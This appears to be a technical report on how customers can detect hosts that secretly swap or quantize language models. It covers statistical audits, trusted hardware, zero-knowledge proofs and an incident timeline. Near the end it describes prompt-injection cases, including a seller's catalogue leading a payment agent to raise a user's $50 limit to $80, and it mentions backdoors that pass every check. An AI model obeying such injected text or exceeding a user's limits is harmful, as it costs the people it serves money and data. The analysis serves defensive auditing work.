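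A better reason to think that criminals have mostly left weights alone is that stealing passwords brings a faster and surer return. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository and the malicious LiteLLM releases wanted passwords, which they could use or sell within hours. Poisoning a model takes longer and benefits the attacker only if the right victim later runs it with enough authority to do damage. This reasoning applies much less to an insider or a government, who can wait.

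## What a customer can detect from outside

Harrow Mutual receives the model's replies and can pay for more, but it can't scan its host's weights. How much the replies reveal depends mostly on how different a substitute is from Corvid-70B and how often the substitute answers.

### Asking the model its name

The simplest test is to ask the endpoint which model it is. Cai and colleagues tried this on four open-weight models and their 8-bit copies, asking each version 500 times. The replies gave only a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When the researchers asked about size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a figure. A host that ran a small Corvid model in place of Corvid-70B would therefore pass this test.

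The name a model gives is also poor evidence of its identity, because the model may have been trained to give that name or may have found it in its instructions. When the researchers added a line telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable, although some contradicted the line.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

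A better test compares the endpoint's replies with those from a *reference*, a source the customer trusts to use the right model. For an open-weight model, this can be the customer's own copy. For a closed model, it is usually the developer's API.

As before, *P*(*y* | *x*) is the specified model's probability of giving reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the endpoint's. Let *π* be the mix of prompts the customer cares about. The audit then chooses between two hypotheses:

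*H*₀: *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* in *π* and every reply *y*

*H*₁: *P*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *Q*(*y* | *x*) for at least one of them.

A test's false alarm rate is the chance that it rejects *H*₀ when the endpoint serves the advertised model. Auditors usually fix this rate in advance at 5% or 1%. The test's *power* is the chance that it rejects *H*₀ when the endpoint serves a different model. Both figures are needed to judge a test, because one that never rejects *H*₀ has no false alarms but also no power.

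The choice of audit prompts, *π*, also matters. In June 2026, an audit using medical questions would not have detected that Anthropic was secretly weakening Fable 5's answers about building frontier models.

The auditor can't just check whether the two sides give the same replies. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens, and two samples from the same model may share no replies.

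### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, get around this by measuring how similar replies are. They use a *kernel*, *k*, a function that scores how alike two replies are. Let *y* and *y*′ be two independent replies from the reference to the same prompt, and *z* and *z*′ two from the endpoint. The *maximum mean discrepancy* is

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

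where E is the average over prompts and replies. If both sides have the same distribution, a reference reply resembles an endpoint reply as much as it resembles another reference reply, and the terms cancel to zero.

The kernel that worked best was the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions where two replies have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *z*) = Σᵢ 1[*yᵢ* = *zᵢ*].

The sum runs over positions 1 to *L*, the maximum length, and the test pads shorter replies. With this kernel, the MMD compares how often the two sides put each token at each position and adds up the squared differences. It therefore ignores how tokens combine. For example, the test cannot distinguish a model that answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability from one that answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. With some other kernels, the test can distinguish any two distributions, but it may need far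 more replies.

Suppose Harrow sends the unfinished sentence "The insurer sent the claimant" four times to its own copy of Corvid-70B and four times to its host, and keeps the first two words of each reply. Harrow's copy returns "a refund" twice, "a cheque" once and "a letter" once. The host returns "the refund" twice, "the cheque" once and "the letter" once.

The four reference replies form six pairs. All six pairs share the first word, and one also shares the second, so the average score is 7/6. The host's replies also average 7/6. Of the 16 pairs with one reply from each side, six share the second word and none shares the first, for an average of 6/16. The estimated MMD is

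7/6 + 7/6 − 2 × 6/16 ≈ 1.58.

A *permutation test* shows whether 1.58 could easily arise by chance. Harrow pools the eight replies and splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. Only two splits give an MMD this large, the real one and its mirror image. If the host were honest, all 70 would be equally likely, so the probability of a result this extreme is 2/70, or about 2.9%, and Harrow would reject *H*₀ at the 5% level. Real audits have too many possible splits to try them all, so auditors shuffle the replies at random many times, always comparing replies to the same prompt.

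Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves, using ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts from Wikipedia. The method had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It also detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

Those results depend on the auditor seeing the tokens, but many APIs return only text. When the researchers compared replies character by character, the test still detected every swap between unrelated models and about three quarters of swaps within the Llama family. It detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate.

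### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on nine companies that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could generate reference replies themselves. Hosts commonly run models at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and the researchers accepted both. They tested each endpoint ten times at a false alarm rate of 1%, and rejected it only if its replies differed from both references in at least half of the tests.

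| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Each audit cost less than $1. Coding problems and general instructions exposed more differences than the Wikipedia prompts, so an audit with only one kind of prompt could have missed some failures.

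The failures show that the replies differed from those of Meta's weights, but not why. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. Yet the sample replies in the paper don't look like they came from another model. When asked to continue a book citation, the reference model gave varying publishers and years, while all three of Perplexity's replies gave "St. Martin's Press, 1988". The researchers requested the same temperature from every host, but the right model could also produce such repetitive replies if Perplexity ran it at a lower one.

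Passing doesn't prove that an endpoint runs at full precision either. Together disclosed at the time that it quantized models, and all four of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and that the company did not see the results before publication.

### When a quantized copy is a substitute

Researchers disagree about how much precision a host may remove. Gao and colleagues accept 16 bits. In the more recent *API-TAIL* test, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) also count a host as honest if it advertises 8-bit weights, but they put hosts with 4-bit weights in a separate group. Cai and colleagues count any undisclosed quantized copy as a substitute.

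The loss of quality doesn't settle whether quantization counts as substitution, because the loss varies between models. In tests by Cai and colleagues, converting Llama-3-8B to 8 bits lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from about 20% to 15%, but the same conversion left Llama-3-70B at about 36%. If only harmful quantization counted as substitution, a host that treated both models the same way could be dishonest about only one of them.

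A better criterion is what the host told the customer. If Harrow's host lists "Corvid-70B, 8-bit" and serves that, Harrow got what it ordered, even if the full-precision model is better. If the host lists only "Corvid-70B", Harrow can reasonably expect the precision at which the developer published the model, so an undisclosed 4-bit copy is a substitute. By this standard, an undisclosed 8-bit copy is also a substitute, though it may not harm Harrow and would be very hard for Harrow to prove.

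### Stress tests of the software methods

Cai and colleagues examined how reliable such tests are against a host that wants to save money without being caught. They first trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its quantized copy. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had recognised different models about 98% of the time, and larger and smaller models from one series about 80% of the time. For quantized copies, its accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance, even with 10,000 training examples from each version.

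In experiments, Model Equality Testing often missed substitution by hosts that mixed genuine replies with replies from an 8-bit copy. For smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy answered every request. It did better on larger models, but when the copy answered only 20% of requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

Some APIs return each token's log probability along with the text. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token. If Harrow's host reported 90% for a certain token, Harrow could run the same text through its own copy of Corvid-70B and check whether it gets the same figure. This needs far fewer replies than comparing text, because every token comes with a number to check.

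But Harrow's copy might give 89% without any substitution. Different chips round numbers differently, and a server's results can depend on which other requests it is processing at the same time. The researchers found that log probabilities varied between two kinds of NVIDIA chip and between versions of the same software, even in a controlled setting. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon Bedrock returned log probabilities. For closed models, the customer also lacks the weights needed to compute the expected values.

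In an early version of the paper, Cai and colleagues nevertheless called log probabilities the strongest software method. But in the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, they conclude that ordinary variation in production systems defeats log probability methods and that software-only detection is "fundamentally unreliable". They recommend trusted hardware instead.

### Partial substitution

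A host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is much harder to catch. Suppose it does this at random to 2% of them. The probability that 50 independent probes all reach the true model is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

More than a third of such audits would collect only genuine replies, and no analysis of those replies could reveal the substitute. Harrow would need 149 probes for a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted reply. The probes also have to be independent. Under Anthropic's sticky routing in August 2025, probes sent in one session would not have been independent.

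The substituted reply also has to look unusual. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such a reply a *tell*. If the host substitutes a share *ε* of requests, and a substitute's reply is a tell with probability *q*, then *m* probes produce at least one tell from the substitute with probability

1 − (1 − *εq*)*ᵐ*.

With *ε* = 2% and *q* = 30%, Harrow would need 498 probes to reach 95%.

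Genuine replies can look unusual too. If 1% of them do, 498 probes will produce about five tells from an honest host and about eight from the dishonest one. An honest host could easily produce eight by chance. Harrow would have to send enough probes to make the gap between the two counts large compared with their random variation. The gap grows in proportion to *m* and the variation only in proportion to √*m*, so halving *ε* means the audit needs about four times as many probes.

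If tells are extremely rare among genuine replies, halving *ε*, the share of queries the substitute answers, only doubles the number of queries needed. Zhang, Zhang and Qin observed roughly this pattern for pairs of commercial models that their test could separate well. Distinguishing a mixed batch from an honest one took about 8 queries when the substitute answered 40% of them, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. These are median counts, based on how often the test ranks the mixed batch as more suspicious than the honest one. Deciding whether to accuse a single host at a fixed false alarm rate takes more queries.

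### Four tests from 2026

Researchers published several new tests in 2026, partly in response to this problem. The table gives each team's own results.

| Test | Access needed | Query cost | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL, by Mei and colleagues | Replies, plus the claimed model's weights | 200 requests, under $0.16, and 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU | With 10% of requests substituted, at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% at any of 26 honest endpoints |
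| IRIS, by Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Replies, plus a trusted endpoint for the claimed model | 80 requests, after collecting reference replies | With 30% substituted, 85% on average for 218 of 272 model pairs | 1.7% |
| DFA, by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* | Replies, plus a trusted endpoint for the claimed model | 250 requests, $0.003 to $0.048, after 5,000 reference requests | With every request substituted, over 99.5% correct decisions for four claimed models | Set at 5% |
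| LIDAR, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* | A coding agent's local record, plus reference runs in the same harness | Six coding tasks, after 90 reference runs per model | With every request substituted, names the right model in 91% to 99% of cases | About 80% balanced accuracy when unregistered models are included |

DFA's 99.5% detection rate is for a host that never serves the claimed model. API-TAIL addresses a different problem, detecting 20 substituted replies among 200, so the rates don't show that DFA is the better test.

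API-TAIL runs each reply through the claimed model and measures how surprising the model finds it. A token's surprisal is *s* = −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave it. The test subtracts the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, *H*, adds up the differences over the reply, and divides by their standard deviation:

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²).

A genuine reply should have a *z* near zero. API-TAIL first picks the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. In the tests, the limit was five to eight such replies out of 200.

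This works well against most substitutes. When 10% of requests were substituted, the median power over all 16 settings was 99%. The exception was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, which Mei and colleagues obtained from two places and substituted for Qwen3.8-27B. On long replies, API-TAIL caught the copy from an outside provider 69% of the time. It almost never caught the copy from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. A customer who is quietly moved back to the previous release might therefore never find out.

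These results conflict less than they seem to with Cai and colleagues' pessimism about software tests, because they mostly concern different substitutes. Mei and colleagues looked for other models and treated 8-bit copies as honest. The 8-bit copies that Cai and colleagues could not detect are still hard to detect. However, API-TAIL shows that partial substitution by a different model is easier to find than the older tests suggested.

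IRIS asks the endpoint for random digits, numbers or short strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each model's replies show their own patterns, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats. A classifier learns these patterns from labelled samples and scores each new reply. The 85% in the table excludes 54 pairs that the researchers judged too similar, often because the models were close relatives. Even if IRIS missed every substitution in those pairs, its average over all 272 would be 68%. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests the substitute answered, with a typical error of about four percentage points if it has samples from that substitute.

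DFA is a simpler test that asks the endpoint five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour. It compares the answer frequencies with those from the developer's official API. Miao and colleagues tested it on 240 pairs drawn from 16 models. For the four claimed models in the cost analysis, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, averaged over 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint. The honest endpoint makes up a sixteenth of that average, so the false alarm rate for these models can't have been above 8%. The team only simulated partial substitution, by mixing stored answers, and used the simulation to estimate the share of substituted requests.

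LIDAR is meant for customers who use a model through a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. The agent's harness adds instructions and tool results to every exchange, which can make a fingerprint based on plain text unreliable. Wang and colleagues instead observe how the agent works. In one task, the agent must run some tests, fix a small bug and confirm that the tests pass. In a second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error. Some models retry immediately, while others look for the cause or change the code, and the customer's own machine records what they do.

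LIDAR was very accurate when the model had to be one of the 24 it had references for. It did much worse when the model could also be one it had no reference for, which is the realistic case for a customer who doesn't know what a host might be running. Each reference also applies to only one harness. Anthropic's updates to Claude Code in spring 2026 changed the agent's behavior but not the model's weights, and a customer comparing the agent with older reference runs might have suspected a different model.

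### Why honest hosts fail

Changes in settings cause the same problem for every test that compares distributions. Suppose Corvid-70B gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature *T*, the server raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 100%. If the host's default is *T* = 0.5, squaring and rescaling gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The weights are correct, but *Q* no longer equals the *P* that Harrow measured at *T* = 1. Rejecting *H*₀ is therefore correct, but Harrow would be wrong to conclude from it that another model answered.

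Hosts choose many such settings without documenting them. Some hosts discard unlikely tokens, penalise repeated words, or add their own instructions to every request. In one experiment, Miao and colleagues kept the right model and changed only its configuration. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, to use lowercase or to reply in a fixed format led DFA to flag it in at least 99% of audits. Small changes affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 less, but some still led DFA to flag it in up to 31% of audits.

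One remedy is to widen the null hypothesis so that the endpoint counts as honest if *Q* = *P_c* for some *c* in *C*. Here *C* is a set of settings that an honest host might use, and *P_c* is the claimed model's distribution under setting *c*. API-TAIL does this by generating replies under 16 to 19 configurations and raising its limit until every configuration passes. When Mei and colleagues left out the configurations with repetition penalties, the false alarm rate for one set of short replies rose from 3.5% to 26.9% because of an endpoint belonging to the model's own developer.

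Widening the hypothesis also makes real substitutes easier to miss. After Mei and colleagues gave Model Equality Testing the same allowance for honest settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried. They had adapted the test to use few replies per prompt, which may have weakened it, but a check with ten replies per prompt gave the same result for two substitutes.

Some of these alarms are only partly false. API-TAIL flagged one host in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones, and that host openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests. This isn't model substitution, but Harrow would want to know if a host did it without saying so.

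In IRIS, Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute this to quantization and differences in the low-level code that runs on the chips. If almost any two hosts differ, finding a difference is weak evidence that one of them has swapped the model. As with the resellers, a match with a specific other model would be stronger evidence.

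### What to compare with

Harrow is in a fairly good position because Corvid-70B is open-weight. Harrow could rent a machine for an hour, generate its own reference replies and run API-TAIL on its own kind of prompts. It would probably catch a host that often uses a different model, but miss one that uses an 8-bit copy or rarely substitutes. A provider that can recognise an audit can defeat any of these tests by serving the right model during the audit. Language models also tend to imitate text in their context, so a substitute that takes over partway through a conversation may pick up the claimed model's style from the earlier replies.

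Customers of closed models can test a reseller by comparing its replies with those from the developer's API, but they have no such reference for testing the developer. When OpenAI sent some Codex requests to GPT-5.2, or Anthropic misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, customers had no more trustworthy copy to compare with. Gao and colleagues suggest using older replies from the same endpoint as the reference. For a small model, 5,000 stored replies to DFA's questions can cost as little as six cents, though the customer has to collect them before anything goes wrong. If later replies differed, the customer would know that something had changed but would still have to ask the provider what it was.

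## Technical proofs that tie a credential to the running model

Several techniques would tie a credential to the model that is running, so that a provider asked about a change could prove its answer.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, use an invented trading bot called AgentX to illustrate the problem. Its owner, Alice, registers it on a blockchain with a public key, a version label and a hash of its model's weights. AgentX signs its trades with the matching private key. If a dishonest operator later replaces the model, the signatures still verify. The public record still shows the old model's hash because nobody recomputes it from the weights in use.

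### A payment agent with a new model

Payment agents have the same weakness. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules that lets an agent shop and pay on a user's behalf. Since version 0.2, released in April 2026, the user doesn't have to be present for the purchase:

1. The user signs a *mandate*, a record of limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. It also contains the agent's public key.
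2. The agent chooses the goods, and the seller signs the checkout.
3. The agent signs a second mandate for that checkout with its private key.
4. The seller and the payment companies check the signatures, match the mandate to the checkout by its hash, and make sure the purchase stays within the user's limits.

None of these checks involves the model. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to AP2, including "unverified LLM model substitution". The paper groups this threat with software builds that nobody can attest, which make swapped components hard to detect. It includes demonstrations only for the eight threats it rates as high, and model substitution isn't one of them, so it doesn't show how much damage a substitute could do. The user's limits still apply whichever model is running. A cheaper model might choose a worse camera, but the seller should refuse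 a purchase above the maximum price.

Credentials in wider use don't cover the model either. SPIFFE is the most mature standard for giving running programs short-lived credentials, and the payments company Block uses it in production, according to Otsuka and colleagues. A SPIFFE credential identifies the machine or container, not the model's weights. Many agents don't even have their own credentials. In a 2026 survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

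### Checking behaviour against a signed profile

Ramil and colleagues propose registering a profile of how an agent normally behaves, such as how fast it responds and how often it refuses requests. Let *b* be the registered value of one of these measurements, *m* its value over a recent period, and *τ* the tolerance. The check raises an alarm if

|*m* − *b*| > *τ*

for any measurement.

In their example, AgentX normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the trading platform observes a response time of 280 milliseconds, the 80-millisecond difference raises an alarm, and Alice revokes the bot's permission to trade. Large trades wait about 13 minutes before going through, so she is in time to stop a pending trade of $50,000.

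The researchers acknowledge that a shift of 30 milliseconds would not raise an alarm. Their proof that the check detects a swap assumes that the swap moves at least one measurement past its tolerance. They are right that this is an honest condition on the guarantee, but it leaves open how many real swaps would meet it.

A dishonest operator could probably stay within the profile quite easily. A smaller model usually answers faster, and the operator can add a short pause to each reply. A brief swap would also be hard to see, even if AgentX made its largest trade of the month during it. The profile uses the 95th percentile of response times over 30 days, which is the time within which the bot answers 95% of requests. A substitute that ran for one day and handled only 3.3% of those requests would barely move that figure, even if it were very slow.

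Honest agents would also trigger alarms, because response time depends on the network and the server as well as the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Ramil and colleagues treat a response time of 220 milliseconds, when 200 was promised, as a sign of possible tampering, although it falls within their own tolerance of 45 milliseconds.

The framework also has the agent sign its measurements with its own key. The signature prevents anyone from altering the measurements later, but an operator who controls the key can sign false ones. A trading platform can time the replies itself, but it can't observe everything in the profile. In the example, the alarm goes to Alice, which helps her if an intruder has replaced the model but doesn't help the people trading with her if she replaced it herself.

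Better measurements would make evasion harder. Wang and colleagues' test compares how coding agents go about a task. They suggest repeating it periodically and treating a lasting deviation as evidence that the model has changed. They call the result behavioural evidence, not attestation of the remote weights. AgentX's profile is the same kind of evidence.

### Signing the model files

A stronger binding starts with the files. CorvidLabs, the invented developer of Corvid-70B, could sign a release in three steps:

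1. It computes a hash of every file in the repository, including the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template.
2. It lists the names and hashes in a single file, called a manifest, and signs the manifest with its private key.
3. Anyone who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

Users must trust that CorvidLabs is honest and has kept its key safe.

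Signing takes little time. At 16-bit precision, Corvid-70B's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, which a machine can hash in a little over two minutes at one gigabyte a second. This happens once per download and doesn't slow the model's replies. Otsuka and colleagues describe efforts to extend SLSA and Sigstore, which developers already use to record the origin of software, to the training and fine-tuning of models. But the practice was far from universal in 2025, judging by OWASP's complaint about the provenance of published models.

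Model signing does not prove which model a remote server loads. Harrow's host could download the signed files, verify every hash and then answer Harrow's requests with a smaller model. The signature does give Harrow a trustworthy hash from CorvidLabs to compare with a measurement taken on the server.

### Measuring what the server loads

A trusted execution environment can provide that measurement. It is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement about the code loaded in it. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint this way, and Corvid's host could do the same:

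1. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the host's own staff can't read or change it, and opens a secure channel to a graphics chip (GPU) with similar protection.
2. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. This hash is called the *measurement*. The start-up code then verifies the disk that holds the remaining software.
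3. The program that runs the model hashes the weights and checks that they match the hash on record for that model's name.
4. The program creates a key pair, and the processor signs a report that contains the measurement and identifies the public key.
5. Harrow checks the processor's signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects from the published source code, and encrypts its requests so that only the measured program can read them.

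The encryption in the last step stops the host from showing Harrow a clean machine and answering from another one. It works only if Harrow connects directly. A gateway that decrypts the traffic removes this protection, unless the measured program also signs each reply.

The measurement covers the weights only indirectly, because Harrow relies on the program to hash them. The program's source code therefore has to be public, though the weights can stay private. Whoever inspects the code also has to check that it doesn't quietly add instructions or steer the model, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5. Either could make the answers worse even when the weights match.

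Customers can't compute the correct hash of a closed model themselves. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash and checking that the hash never changes. This would show that the model hadn't changed since the first check, but not that it was the model the provider had advertised.

To measure the cost, the researchers ran Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without the protection.

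| Measurement | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% fewer |

Cai and colleagues consider the last row the most important, because hosts serve many customers at once and charge by the token. Few users would notice an extra 11 milliseconds. But the test used a small model on a single GPU. Corvid-70B at 16-bit precision needs more memory than one H100 usually has, and the test doesn't include the overhead of protecting traffic between several GPUs.

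NVIDIA already sells chips with the feature, in its Hopper and Blackwell lines. According to Cai and colleagues, the main barrier in 2025 was getting providers to adopt it. A host has to pair the GPUs with suitable processors, open its software to inspection and offer attestation to customers. A host that saves money by serving a smaller model than it advertises has a reason not to do this.

### Keys that depend on the measurement

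Trusted hardware could also prevent the swap in the AgentX case. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a system for agent credentials. In its cloud version, a service releases an agent's keys only after the attestation matches an expected measurement, and each credential lasts for one task. If the measurement covered the model and somebody replaced it, AgentX would get no key for its next task.

The design gives weaker assurance on a developer's own computer, where a security chip protects the key. It would also do little for Harrow, whose agent calls a model over the internet. The measurement would cover only the agent's own environment, so the agent would receive its keys whichever model the host was running.

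These proofs rely on the hardware maker's competence instead of the provider's honesty. In 2025, attacks such as TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

That exclusion matters more for model substitution than for many other uses, because the company under suspicion may own the server. A dishonest host with an extracted key could sign a false report that it was running Corvid-70B, and Harrow couldn't detect the lie. The risk is lower if the host rents its machines from a large cloud company and can't open them, but Harrow would then be trusting the cloud company as well as the chip maker.

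### A proof for each answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It could tie an answer to a model without any special hardware. The host first publishes a commitment to the model's weights *W*,

*C* = Com(*W*, *r*),

where *r* is a secret random number. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the weights from *C*, and the host can't later claim that *C* stood for different weights. When Harrow sends a request *x*, the host computes the reply

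*y* = *M_W*(*x*)

and a proof that the weights behind *C* produced *y* from *x*. Harrow checks the proof using only *C*, *x* and *y*. The proof also has to cover the random numbers used to choose tokens. Otherwise, the host could generate many replies and send whichever it liked.

The main advantage of attaching a proof to every answer is that the provider gains nothing by recognising an audit. *Trust from afar* found in experiments on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that the choice of test questions affected detection more than how the model had been altered. A single question from a mixed set exposed a system that switched models to defeat one kind of question. But no statistical test alone can rule out a provider that switches to the right model for the whole audit, so the paper proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each response.

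Harrow would have to trust the mathematics and also know that *C* stands for Corvid-70B. The host of an open-weight model can reveal *r* and let anyone recompute *C*, but with a closed model the proof shows only that the same committed model answered each time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) discusses work by Coslett, who argues that a proof about a model's answer is trustworthy only once the customer knows which model is running, and uses trusted hardware to establish that. The paper goes further and generates a network's weights from the agent's secret key, so that anyone checking the agent would notice different weights. This can't work for Corvid-70B, whose weights come from training on text.

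The computational overhead is much harder to accept than with trusted hardware. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 300-token reply from Corvid-70B takes about 42 trillion operations, and the proof has to account for them. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large language models as substantial. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as Corvid-70B.

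Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so a host might first have to convert the model to lower precision. Harrow would then receive a valid proof about a quantized copy rather than the original model. For models of this size, the technique is still used mostly in research.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Recomputation is the simplest of these checks:

1. The host records each request, its settings and the reply, and signs the record.
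2. A verifier later picks some of the records at random.
3. The verifier runs those requests on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results.

The host has to commit to its answers before it knows which ones a verifier will check, so it can't gain by recognising test questions, as it might in an ordinary audit. Suppose Harrow sends 10,000 requests in a month and the host answers 200 of them with a smaller model. A verifier who recomputes 100 records has about an 87% chance of including at least one substituted reply. This takes roughly 1% of the original computation, though the verifier also has to keep a copy of the model ready.

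A test may fail to recognise a substituted reply even when its sample includes one. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services running Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B and set the models to always choose the most probable token, which should remove the randomness. The outputs never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies, probably because of the same hardware and software differences that disturb log probabilities.

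A verifier who insisted on identical text would therefore accuse honest hosts, but allowing small differences would probably let some quantized copies through, for the same reason that outside statistical tests miss them. SVIP, a protocol that Otsuka and colleagues describe, tries to avoid this problem by turning the model's internal calculations into a signal that an outsider can check. This signal ties a reply to a particular model more directly than the reply's text does.

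Customers have to trust the verifier and its copy of the model. Harrow could verify Corvid-70B itself because the model is open-weight, but the developer of a closed model would have to give its weights to an auditor or check its own work. Many services also withheld information that a verifier would need. In March 2025, only seven of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues compared returned any token probabilities, and four gave customers only partial control over the settings that shape a reply. Cai and colleagues called for standard protocols for verifiable inference, so there was little for customers to adopt at the time.

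### When every check passes

Suppose CorvidLabs signs its release, the host attests its server, and every answer arrives with a proof. If someone planted a backdoor during training, every check will still pass, because the poisoned model is the one that CorvidLabs signed and the host is running.

Prompt injection can also hijack a clean model through the text it reads. *TessPay* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, runs the agent in trusted hardware "as a defense against injection attacks" and includes the attestation in its record of each completed task. The hardware can stop an intruder from altering the agent's code, but a prompt injection doesn't need to alter it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that attestation confirms that the right code is running but can't distinguish genuine reasoning from hijacked reasoning. In their example, a manipulated agent steals data while a valid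 zero-knowledge proof shows that it had permission to use the database.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure in payments. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The seller claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom", and the agent writes the higher figure into the mandate. A second agent should object, but after a careless update to its instructions, it accepts such explanations. The user sees no warning and approves, and the seller charges $80, even though every signature is valid and nobody has replaced a model.

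Their remedy includes a fixed rule, outside the model, that rejects any maximum above the one the user gave. Harrow's £500 payment limit is the same kind of rule, and a false claim for £400 would still get past it.

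## Why discovery usually comes late

Few services offer any of these proofs, so people usually discover a substitution or a poisoned release indirectly, through signs such as a crash, a run of complaints or an odd log entry. In the cases with known dates, discovery took from six minutes to more than five months.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Who found it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
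| Resellers' swapped models | Unknown | September to December 2025 | Researchers at CISPA | Fingerprint tests |
| ChatGPT's safety routing | Unknown | By September 2025 | Users | Stricter replies in emotional conversations |
| Codex rerouting | February 2026 | 12 February, within 12 days | A subscriber | Slow replies, then a model name in a log |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | 9 June 2026 | The same day | A reader of the system card | Anthropic's own description of it |
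| Claude's misrouted short requests | 5 August 2025 | After three to four weeks | Anthropic | Persistent complaints from users |
| Claude's corrupted tokens | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September, within eight days | Anthropic | Complaints, with stray Thai or Chinese characters in some replies |
| Claude Code's discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April, within 15 days | Anthropic | Complaints that Claude was forgetful |
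| Novita's misrouted MiniMax requests | 28 May 2026 | About 11 November, after 167 days | Novita | Possibly the canary tests by Dragos |
| LiteLLM, March release | 24 March 2026, 10:39 UTC | 11:48, after 69 minutes | An engineer at FutureSearch | A crashed computer |
| Telnyx | 27 March 2026 | After 1 hour 45 minutes | Someone who reported it to PyPI | Not stated by PyPI |
| Axios | 31 March 2026 | After six minutes | Socket's scanner | Inspection of the code |
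| TanStack | 11 May 2026, 19:20 UTC | After six minutes by scanner, 20 to 30 minutes in public | Socket, then a StepSecurity researcher | Inspection of the code |

### Files that anyone can inspect

People found the malicious packages within minutes or hours, but most of the model substitutions with known dates went unnoticed for days, weeks or months. An obvious explanation is that malware does something visible on a machine, while a substitute model returns plausible text. The March release of LiteLLM fits this explanation. FutureSearch installed it unintentionally, as a dependency of a code editor plugin, and noticed it only when a computer crashed.

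The explanation doesn't fit Axios or TanStack, which were both discovered without a crash. According to Appwrite, Socket says its scanner flagged every malicious TanStack version within six minutes of publication. A better explanation is that a package is a public file, identical for everyone who downloads it. A security company can read it without being a customer, and one finding protects everyone who uses the package. A model's reply goes to a single customer and may differ next time, so outsiders can't inspect the replies Harrow Mutual receives.

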